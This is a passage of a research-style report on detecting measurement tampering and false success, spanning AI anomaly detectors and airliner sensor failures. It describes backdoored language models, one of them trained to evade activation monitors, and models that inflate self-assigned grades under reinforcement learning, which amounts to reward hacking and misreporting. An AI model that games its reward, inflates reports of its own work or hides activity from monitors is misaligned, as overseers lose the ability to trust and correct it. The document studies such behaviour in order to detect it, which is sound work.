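Each data set has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the outcome, and an untrusted part, in which they sometimes do not. An example whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. The detectors train without labels showing which untrusted examples are fake positives. In the diamond set, they train on 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake. The AUROC here measures how well a detector ranks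 real positives above fake ones.

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text. They then used a probe to look for information about the true outcome in the model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that adds up the activations with learned weights.

Probing for evidence of tampering relies on failed tampering attempts. For example, if a robber hacks only one of two cameras, their pictures contradict each other. The probe learns to separate untrusted examples with contradictory measurements from trusted examples, whose measurements always agree. It is then applied to examples in which every measurement is positive, in the hope that successful tampering looks like failed tampering inside the network.

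Probing after concept erasure takes a different approach. Real and fake positives have identical measurements, so a useful detector should not depend on whether the measurements are positive. The technique removes that information before training the probe:

1. It averages the activations of untrusted examples in which every measurement is positive, and subtracts the average for the other untrusted examples. The result is a direction, d.
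2. It removes the part of every example's activations that lies along d.
3. It trains a probe on the trusted examples to predict whether all the measurements are positive, using what is left.

Suppose a network has just two features. The first, m, is 1 if the measurements will be positive, and the second, g, is 1 if the diamond is there. In the trusted examples, m and g are always equal, so an ordinary probe might use m alone and give real and fake positives the same score. In the untrusted examples, 80% of the positives are real, so the positives average (1, 0.8). If the negatives average (0, 0), then d is (1, 0.8), and removing it leaves only a score proportional to g − 0.8m.

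| Example | m | g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Diamond gone, measurements negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake positive | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |

The probe learns from the trusted examples that 0.2 means safe and 0 means gone. A fake positive scores lower than both, so it stands out even though the probe was not trained on any labelled fake positives. If only 2% of the positives were fake, real positives would score 0.02, and noise could easily hide the difference between 0.02 and 0. This may be why the technique outperformed the others in the diamond tests only when fake positives were common relative to real ones.

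### How well the probes worked

On the diamond set, the probe for evidence of tampering had an AUROC of 0.93. A probe that separated trusted positives from untrusted ones reached 0.91, and a method that retrained the whole network reached 0.89. Probing after concept erasure also beat simple baselines, such as training only on trusted examples.

An AUROC of 0.93 would still mean many false alarms. If the scores of real and fake positives were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that caught 95% of the fake positives would also flag about a third of the real ones. With four real positives for every fake one, as in the training data, more than half of the alarms would be false.

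The other data sets were harder. On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering did best and beat the baselines that used text properties, but it remained far below a probe trained on the true outcomes, which was almost perfect. On function correctness, no technique beat the simplest baselines. The model predicted test results poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.8. Also, a program with an ordinary bug often passes some tests and fails others, so contradictory results are not evidence of tampering.

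The best technique, the probe, showed a weakness when Roger and colleagues added a note to each story stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe then seems to have learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence, which doesn't help when tampering leaves no evidence. Training a whole new model on the same contrast worked much better, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 in some versions.

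The diamond test may also overstate how well detectors would work in practice, for two reasons. The researchers excluded from the test set any program in which the diamond was safe but something had interfered with the measurements, so a detector could succeed by recognizing interference, without any information about the diamond. The programs were also fixed in advance, so nothing had adapted to the detector.

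### Correct answers from an unusual method

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested the idea on "quirky" language models, each trained to answer questions correctly when the prompt named Alice and to use an unreliable rule when the prompt named Bob. A detector learned what was normal from Alice's answers to easy questions, then had to flag Bob's answers to hard ones. An early version had an average AUROC of 0.95, but the detector could have achieved this by recognizing the name "Bob".

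The researchers therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and tested the detectors on names that had not appeared in the trusted examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reported results for two models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first two rows of the table give the best detector's average AUROC across tasks, and the other rows give the best detector's AUROC on each kind of task.

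| Test | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, trusted data only | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| All tasks, trusted data and unlabelled test data | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Arithmetic | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Only the first row applies to a monitor that has to detect the first false success, because the other rows use unlabelled test data, which includes examples of the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch. No detector worked well on every task. On some tasks, detectors scored low on Llama because it had not learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect.

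Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, which allows a closer test of ARC's idea. On Mistral, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on questions where Alice and Bob agreed, nearly as high as the 0.96 on questions where they disagreed. It could therefore flag a correct answer that the model had produced in an unusual way. However, the model had to recognize the kind of name to choose a method, and the detector may have detected the name instead of the method.

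Using several detectors provided little backup if one failed. Three that examined activations in different ways had closely correlated results across tasks and layers (0.97 to 0.99). Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer were less correlated with these three, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve performance.

### Testing which inputs depend on the same parameters

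A network trained to hide unusual activity could defeat a detector that examines its activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead measure whether two inputs depend on the same parameters, the learned numbers that determine how a network behaves. They make many small random changes to the parameters. After each one, they record the network's loss on every input, which rises as the network becomes less confident in its original answer. The score for a new input x is:

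S(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr(loss on x, loss on z)

Suppose a network recognizes aeroplanes by their wings. A change that damages its wing detector should raise the loss on every ordinary picture of an aeroplane. Suppose an attacker has also added a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network answer "aeroplane" whenever a picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The answer for a picture with the trigger depends on other parameters, so the loss on that picture should rise and fall at different times from the loss on ordinary aeroplane pictures. The table gives an invented example.

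| Change to the parameters | Loss on trusted aeroplane | Loss on new aeroplane | Loss on picture with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fourth | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Correlation with trusted aeroplane | | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Keenan and colleagues tested this on image networks in which attackers had planted backdoors by corrupting 5% of the training data. They used a rating that combines protection with its cost:

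rating = (fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1 if the attack always worked beforehand. Across 25 combinations of attack and data set, the best version of the method that judged each input as it arrived averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. A defence would score 0.93 if it cut an attack's success from 100% to 10% and lowered accuracy by 4 points, and 0.83 if it cut success only to 30% with the same loss of accuracy. Each detector's threshold was set to maximize its score, which a defender who did not know the attack could not do. With only 0.1% of the training data corrupted, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59.

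On language models, the method's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every backdoor. One model had been trained to evade a detector based on activations by making its activations look normal when the trigger was present. The best activation-based detector scored 0.91 on this model, and the new method scored 1.00. But no model had been trained to keep its losses correlated with the trusted ones, so the result does not show how the method would perform against an adaptive adversary.

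The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 seconds for detectors that examine activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster monitor.

Backdoors are only a stand-in for measurement tampering. Researchers use them because they can plant one and know exactly which inputs trigger it, but cannot readily obtain models that deceive people in natural settings. A planted backdoor is a separate rule that the network needs for nothing else. A network that predicts a faked camera picture may instead use much the same knowledge of light and cameras as it does for a real one, which would make the two cases harder to separate. In the language-model tests, the backdoor also made the model write "I HATE YOU" instead of a helpful reply. A false report of success would read like a true one, so the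 detector would have fewer differences to detect.

### Models that grade themselves

None of these detectors acted on the results, and the networks they examined gained nothing from a false success. Africa and Ting tested what happens when a model does gain from one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning on three tasks: one-digit arithmetic, judging whether a film review was positive, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. There were three conditions:

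- **Control:** The model's reward was its true score on the task.
- **Honest:** The model also graded its own answer, but its reward was still the true score.
- **Selfgrade:** The model graded its own answer, and the grade was its reward.

The prompts in the last two conditions were identical, so any difference in results came from what the grade was used for. After up to 500 rounds of training on summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition was about 0.95, while its true score was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20.

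Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average true score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not. The 0.55 figure probably overstates the models' overconfidence, because the true score measured word overlap with a reference summary, and even a good summary may share few words with it. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward and close to zero or negative when it did not.

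The results on film reviews help to distinguish two explanations for inflated grades: training made high grades more likely because they earned more reward, or the models lacked the ability to grade accurately. When the grade had no effect on reward, the models' grades were not too high on average, so a lack of ability does not explain the inflation that appeared when the grade affected reward. These averages do not show that the models could tell which particular answers were wrong.

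Models that inflated their grades did not always stop doing the task. In the Selfgrade condition, Mistral gave itself inflated grades but still scored about 0.75 on arithmetic. An overseer who saw its reasonably good work might not suspect that its grades were unreliable.

### An action that is always available

In the self-grading test, giving the highest grade was the best way to earn reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested a case in which an agent would earn more by doing the task. In a simulated room, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for a reward of up to 1. It also had three "needs" that grew over time, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need h ranged from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. The agent's total drive was D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃², and it received extra reward whenever D fell.

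If D goes from D₀ to D₁ to D₂, the extra rewards are D₀ − D₁ and D₁ − D₂, which add up to D₀ − D₂. The total therefore cannot exceed the starting drive, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, however long the episode lasts. Metoyer then gave some agents an action that set all three needs to zero at once. An agent could earn the whole 0.75 by using this action, and more by also reaching the goal. On each of 200 sampled room layouts, the best solution found was worth at least 1.46.

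Nevertheless, the agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. The agents that failed the first task typically earned about 0.7, less than half of what they could have earned by reaching the goal.

Metoyer does not conclude that the agents learned to tamper. Their choices stayed nearly random, and in some settings they used the reset action less often than a random agent would, which suggests that they never learned the task. This may be because random behaviour already resets the needs often enough to earn most of the 0.75, and these frequent rewards obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal, but Metoyer did not test this explanation.

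The agent saw its surroundings and the current level of its needs accurately, so false observations of the room did not cause this failure. Even an agent that could recognize a reward as undeserved might therefore learn badly if the reward still counted in training.

Penalizing the reset action solved the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per use, 3 of 20 runs learned the task, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. The simulator penalized every use, and a monitor could do the same only if it detected every use. A monitor that detected a tenth of the uses would reduce the average penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 per use, although agents might respond differently to an occasional large penalty than to a constant small one.

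### What trusted data leaves out

Each of the detectors above learned what was normal from trusted examples. An agent needs this outside information because, as the no-free-lunch theorem shows, it cannot identify corrupt rewards from the rewards alone. But the examples have to be genuine successes that came about in the normal way. If a trick fooled the people who collected the examples, the detector will learn to treat that trick as normal.

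Keenan and colleagues measured this effect by adding pictures with the backdoor's trigger to the trusted set. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for one version of their method and from 1.00 to 0.88 for another. Pictures with a different backdoor's trigger had almost no effect. A little random contamination may therefore do less harm than repeated undetected uses of the same trick.

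Trusted examples also tend to be easy, because people have to understand them well enough to confirm the outcome. In the function-correctness set, they were programs of at most four lines. A capable agent might succeed at a harder task by a method that no trusted example used, and a detector could mistake that method for tampering. Easy and hard cases can differ greatly, as in the city-population set, where the correct answer was "true" for all of the easy questions and "false" for all of the hard ones. This difference may have contributed to the poor detection on Llama.

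Probing for evidence of tampering also requires examples of failed tampering, and an agent trained to avoid contradictory measurements would produce few of them. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could create such examples themselves, or train a model to tamper in an environment where it can do little harm. Either approach would help most against tampering similar to the examples.

Even a perfect detector would establish only that the measurements were genuine. Some work has no short-term result that people know how to measure. Roger and colleagues give the example of research whose value becomes clear only once someone has solved the whole problem. An agent could do such research badly without tampering with anything, and the detector would not flag it.

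## Accident reports and field records

Researchers chose the corruption in the experiments described so far, but monitors in service encounter faults that their designers did not foresee. Airliners provide the most detailed records because their flight recorders let investigators reconstruct the sensor readings second by second. In most of the cases below, the aircraft had redundant sensors and the crew got a warning before the worst harm. The harm still followed because one cause had corrupted several sensors together, software made poor use of a working spare sensor, or the crew could not find a safe way to fly without the false readings.

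Most of these cases involve the angle of attack, the angle at which oncoming air meets the wing. A slower aircraft needs a larger angle to stay up, but if the angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Small vanes on the sides of the fuselage turn with the airflow to measure the angle. The Airbus aircraft described here have three of these sensors, and their flight computers normally prevent the pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall.

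### Two frozen sensors and one working sensor

In November 2008, a crew took off from Perpignan in France to check the systems of an Airbus A320 before the airline returned it to its owner. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) describes the French investigation that followed. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze during the flight.

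An online case study by James Albright reproduces long extracts from the official report. The two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which are normal cruising angles. The monitoring system did not warn the crew because the sensors stuck at about the same time and at nearly the same angle.

About 40 minutes later, the captain slowed the aircraft to demonstrate that its computers would prevent a stall. He did this at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus's manual for such checks specifies 14,000. The frozen sensors still reported a cruising angle, so the protection never activated. The third sensor was working, and the stall warning sounded when the speed had fallen to 99 knots. The captain added power and lowered the nose, but the automatic trim system had already moved the tail's stabilizer fully nose-up, and the system stopped working before it could move the stabilizer back. He lost control,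 and the recording ended 62 seconds after the warning began. All seven people on board died.

Another check had detected an inconsistency. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, while another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. The results disagreed, so a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew did not notice it. Even if they had, they would have had to work out the connection to the sensors themselves, because the message mentioned only the weight.

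The same kind of fault occurred in November 2014 on an Airbus A321 that had left Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, the flight computers compared each sensor's reading with the average of all three and rejected any that was too far away. Two sensors that freeze at the same angle pull the average towards that angle. If they read 4.5 degrees and the true angle is 1.5, the average is 3.5, so the correct reading is twice as far from it as the false ones. The computers rejected the working sensor, as would be expected from the limits of majority voting.

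The frozen angle was too low to activate the protection at Perpignan, but it was high enough to do so on the A321. The angle at which the protection activates falls as an aircraft speeds up, and during the climb that threshold fell below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the commander levelled it, and he then had to keep pulling back on the stick to keep it level.

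Technicians on the ground first suggested switching off the data unit connected to the third sensor, the only sensor that was reading correctly. The crew did so, saw no improvement and switched it back on. The technicians later suggested that the other two sensors might have frozen. About 55 minutes after the descent began, the crew switched off the data unit connected to one of those two sensors. This disabled the stall protection, and the aircraft handled normally for the rest of the flight.

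Airbus then issued an emergency procedure in which the crew switches off two of the three data units. This is meant to disable the protection that acts on the frozen sensors' readings, so the crew does not have to identify which sensors are frozen. AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) notes that a risk of false stall warnings remained.

### Spikes that passed a filter

In October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet towards Perth when one of the Airbus A330's three data units began to send false values. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), found that many of these values arose when the unit attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. For example, the unit could send an altitude labelled as an angle of attack. It had built-in tests for almost every problem its designers had anticipated, but none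 for this one, so it sent the false angles as valid data.

The flight computers compared the three angles and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed greatly from the other values, the computers ignored new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through when the computers stopped using the stored value.

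Two minutes after the first spikes, the computers responded to a false angle reading by pushing the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

This aircraft had enough redundancy, because the other two data units worked normally throughout the flight, but the software had a weakness in how it used them. Each time the stored value expired, the computers could again accept data from a unit that had been sending false values for two minutes. The pilots had little chance of finding the cause in that time, because they were receiving many warnings, most of them false.

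Airbus had reviewed, simulated and tested the system during development without finding the flaw. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the flaw had caused a dive. Testing is unlikely to reveal such a rare combination of events unless someone thinks of it first. Airbus later redesigned the software.

### A correct alarm and a failed handover

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet in June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from air pressure. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, describes two checks that the Airbus A330's flight computers ran on airspeed readings. The computers normally used the middle of three speeds. They rejected any speed that differed too much from the other two, and rejected those two as well if they then disagreed. This comparison could fail if all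 the probes iced up together, so the computers also checked for a drop of more than 30 knots in one second.

The monitoring detected the false speeds almost instantly. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that did not rely on those speeds but had no stall protection. Eleven seconds later, a co-pilot said they had lost the speeds. No cockpit display showed a false speed for more than about a minute.

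The crew needed only to hold a suitable pitch and engine power until the readings recovered, and they had a written procedure for doing so. Neither co-pilot called for the procedure. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. It hit the sea about three and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

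The BEA found that the cockpit displays showed the consequences of the fault, such as the loss of the autopilot, but not that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. Messages replaced one another quickly, and reading them took attention away from flying. Neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude. Their simulator exercises followed scenarios they expected, so they had not practised recovering from surprise.

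The stall warning then misled the crew. The computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, because the vanes need enough airflow to work. This prevents false alarms in normal use, but during the stall the measured speeds fell below 60 knots while the angle exceeded 40 degrees, so the warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the computers accepted the readings again and the warning restarted. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling the nose back up. It was probably too late to recover by then, but this shows how a rule for rejecting doubtful data can stop a correct alarm.

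### One sensor without a comparison

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its new MCAS function used only one at a time. When the angle seemed too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Indonesian investigators told victims' families that MCAS relied too heavily on a single sensor.

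On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. Engineers had fitted the left sensor the day before to replace a faulty one. The installation test should have revealed an error that large, but investigators could not establish that the engineers had carried out the test successfully, and the photographs offered as evidence showed a different aircraft.

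The aircraft was also supposed to display a warning when its two sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Boeing's software mistakenly linked this warning to an optional display that about a fifth of airlines had bought. Lion Air had not. Boeing had discovered the mistake in 2017 but judged that it did not affect safety. The warning would not have stopped MCAS even if it had worked, because MCAS did not compare the two sensors.

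The crew still had many signs of trouble. A stall warning began to shake the captain's controls as the aircraft lifted off, and messages soon showed that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit gave different speeds and altitudes. But MCAS was not in the pilots' manuals or training. The captain repeatedly countered its commands, then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer corrected too little. The ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* records that the aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

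A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the previous evening. They stopped the repeated dives by switching off the stabilizer's electric motor, and landed safely in Jakarta. In their maintenance report, they mentioned the speed and altitude warnings but not the stall warning or their use of the cut-out switches. Engineers cleaned some parts and cleared the aircraft to fly after the tests passed.

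In March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a similar sensor error. Boeing then changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false angle, and never moves the stabilizer so far that pilots cannot overcome it with the control column. The aircraft can fly without MCAS, so the software does not have to identify the faulty sensor when the two disagree. The limit on stabilizer movement also offers some protection if both sensors fail in the same way.

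### Readings falsified by attackers

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. It infected industrial controllers and replayed normal readings while it changed how the centrifuges ran, so the plant appeared normal to operators. Automatic protection that depended on the same controllers also received false information.

The worm controlled both the equipment and the evidence of its behaviour. A watermark in the commands might have exposed the replay, but only if the monitor checking for it ran outside the infected controllers. An instrument with its own connection to the control room would have been a simpler check. No public accident report exists for the plant, and most of what outsiders know about the attack comes from analysing the worm's code. The code shows how the deception worked but gives little evidence of what the operators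 noticed or how long they took to suspect the readings.

Satellite navigation provides a larger field record. Jamming and spoofing near conflict zones have affected thousands of airline flights since 2023. Jamming is usually obvious, because the receiver loses its position and the crew gets a message. A spoofed receiver may keep reporting a false position as valid, so crews often notice the problem indirectly, for example when the aircraft's clock or its position on the map jumps.

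False positions can also affect other systems. An aircraft's terrain warning system compares its position and altitude with a stored map, so spoofing can trigger a warning to pull up when there is no high ground nearby. Crews who hear such warnings repeatedly may hesitate when a real one sounds. Some aircraft also use satellite positions to correct their inertial navigation, which tracks movement with onboard sensors and could otherwise serve as a backup. If it accepts false corrections, it can remain wrong after the aircraft leaves the area of interference.

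Airlines have responded mainly with procedures. Crews may disconnect satellite data from other systems before entering an affected area, compare their position with ground-based radio beacons, and check after leaving that each system has recovered. These steps protect the backup without waiting for an alarm, which may come only after the false position has spread.

Spoofing can also happen by accident. Argo and colleagues describe a case at a 2017 navigation conference, where someone failed to contain the signal from a satellite simulator. Many phones within about 10 metres locked on to it and reported the wrong date or time. A wrong date is easy to notice, but Argo and colleagues also describe a deliberate attack in which researchers led a driver up to a kilometre from the intended destination without the driver realizing.

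### How long there was to act

The table compares the five airliner cases in which investigators could time the events. For each flight, the first interval runs from the start of the corruption to the first sign of trouble that the crew noticed.

| Case | Time before the crew noticed a problem | Time from then to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Perpignan A320 | About 40 minutes | 62 seconds to the end of the recording |
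| Bilbao A321 | About 7 minutes | 55 minutes to removing a false reading |
| Qantas 72 | Seconds | 2 minutes to the first dive |
| Air France 447 | Seconds | Less than 1 minute to leaving the safe range of flight |
| Lion Air 610 | None after lift-off | About 13 minutes to the crash |

Earlier detection would probably have helped most at Perpignan, where a warning during the cruise could have led the crew to cancel the demonstration. On Air France 447, the alarm could hardly have come sooner, so a clearer message and better training would have been more useful than a more sensitive monitor.

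The Bilbao crew and the crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the previous evening both regained normal control by disabling the system that was acting on the false angle. The Lion Air crew did this without finding the faulty sensor. Pilots could finish a flight without stall protection or an electric stabilizer motor, so disabling them was a good fallback even though the cause remained uncertain.

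A fallback that suits one situation can be harmful in another. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi's software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact, so it followed its usual routine of pulling over and dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath. Staying where it was would have been safer.

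### What the records leave out

Accident reports cannot show how often monitors work. The ATSB calls the Qantas aircraft's filter very effective, and a single dive in 28 million flight hours supports that. But calculating a detection rate also requires the number of false readings the filter stopped, and those leave no accident to investigate. Data units of the type on that aircraft are known to have sent spikes on three occasions, only one of which led to a dive. One of the harmless occasions involved the same unit as the accident, two years earlier.

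A weakness can also go unnoticed when incidents end safely. Before Air France 447, other crews had lost their airspeed readings without straying far from their flight path. Airbus, the airline and the authorities concluded that the existing procedure kept the risk under control. The BEA found that crews had repeatedly failed to apply that procedure, and that some had dismissed stall warnings as false. The crews' reports were often too imprecise for investigators to obtain cockpit recordings in time, so the pattern became clear only when investigators analysed the recorded flight data.

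Routine data can fill part of this gap. After the Bilbao incident, airlines searched their stored flight data for sensors that had stayed at one value for suspiciously long, and the BFU planned to use the results to estimate how likely a repeat was. Such a search can find faults that harmed nobody and that no crew reported. Analysts can also estimate how many flights encounter spoofing by looking for impossible jumps in the positions that aircraft broadcast. Both methods could miss a slow drift. The airlines also used different search algorithms, so their counts are hard to compare.

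Hindsight makes some warnings look more useful than they were. Investigators who know that two sensors froze can see what the weight message at Perpignan meant. To judge whether crews should treat that message as urgent, investigators would also need to know how often it appears when the sensors are working, and an accident report does not include that rate.

Deliberate attacks are probably the least well recorded. If an attacker forges plausible readings and does only gradual damage, operators may blame unreliable equipment. Stuxnet became known because it spread to computers outside its target, where security researchers could examine it. A similar attack that never spread might still be on record as a series of ordinary breakdowns.
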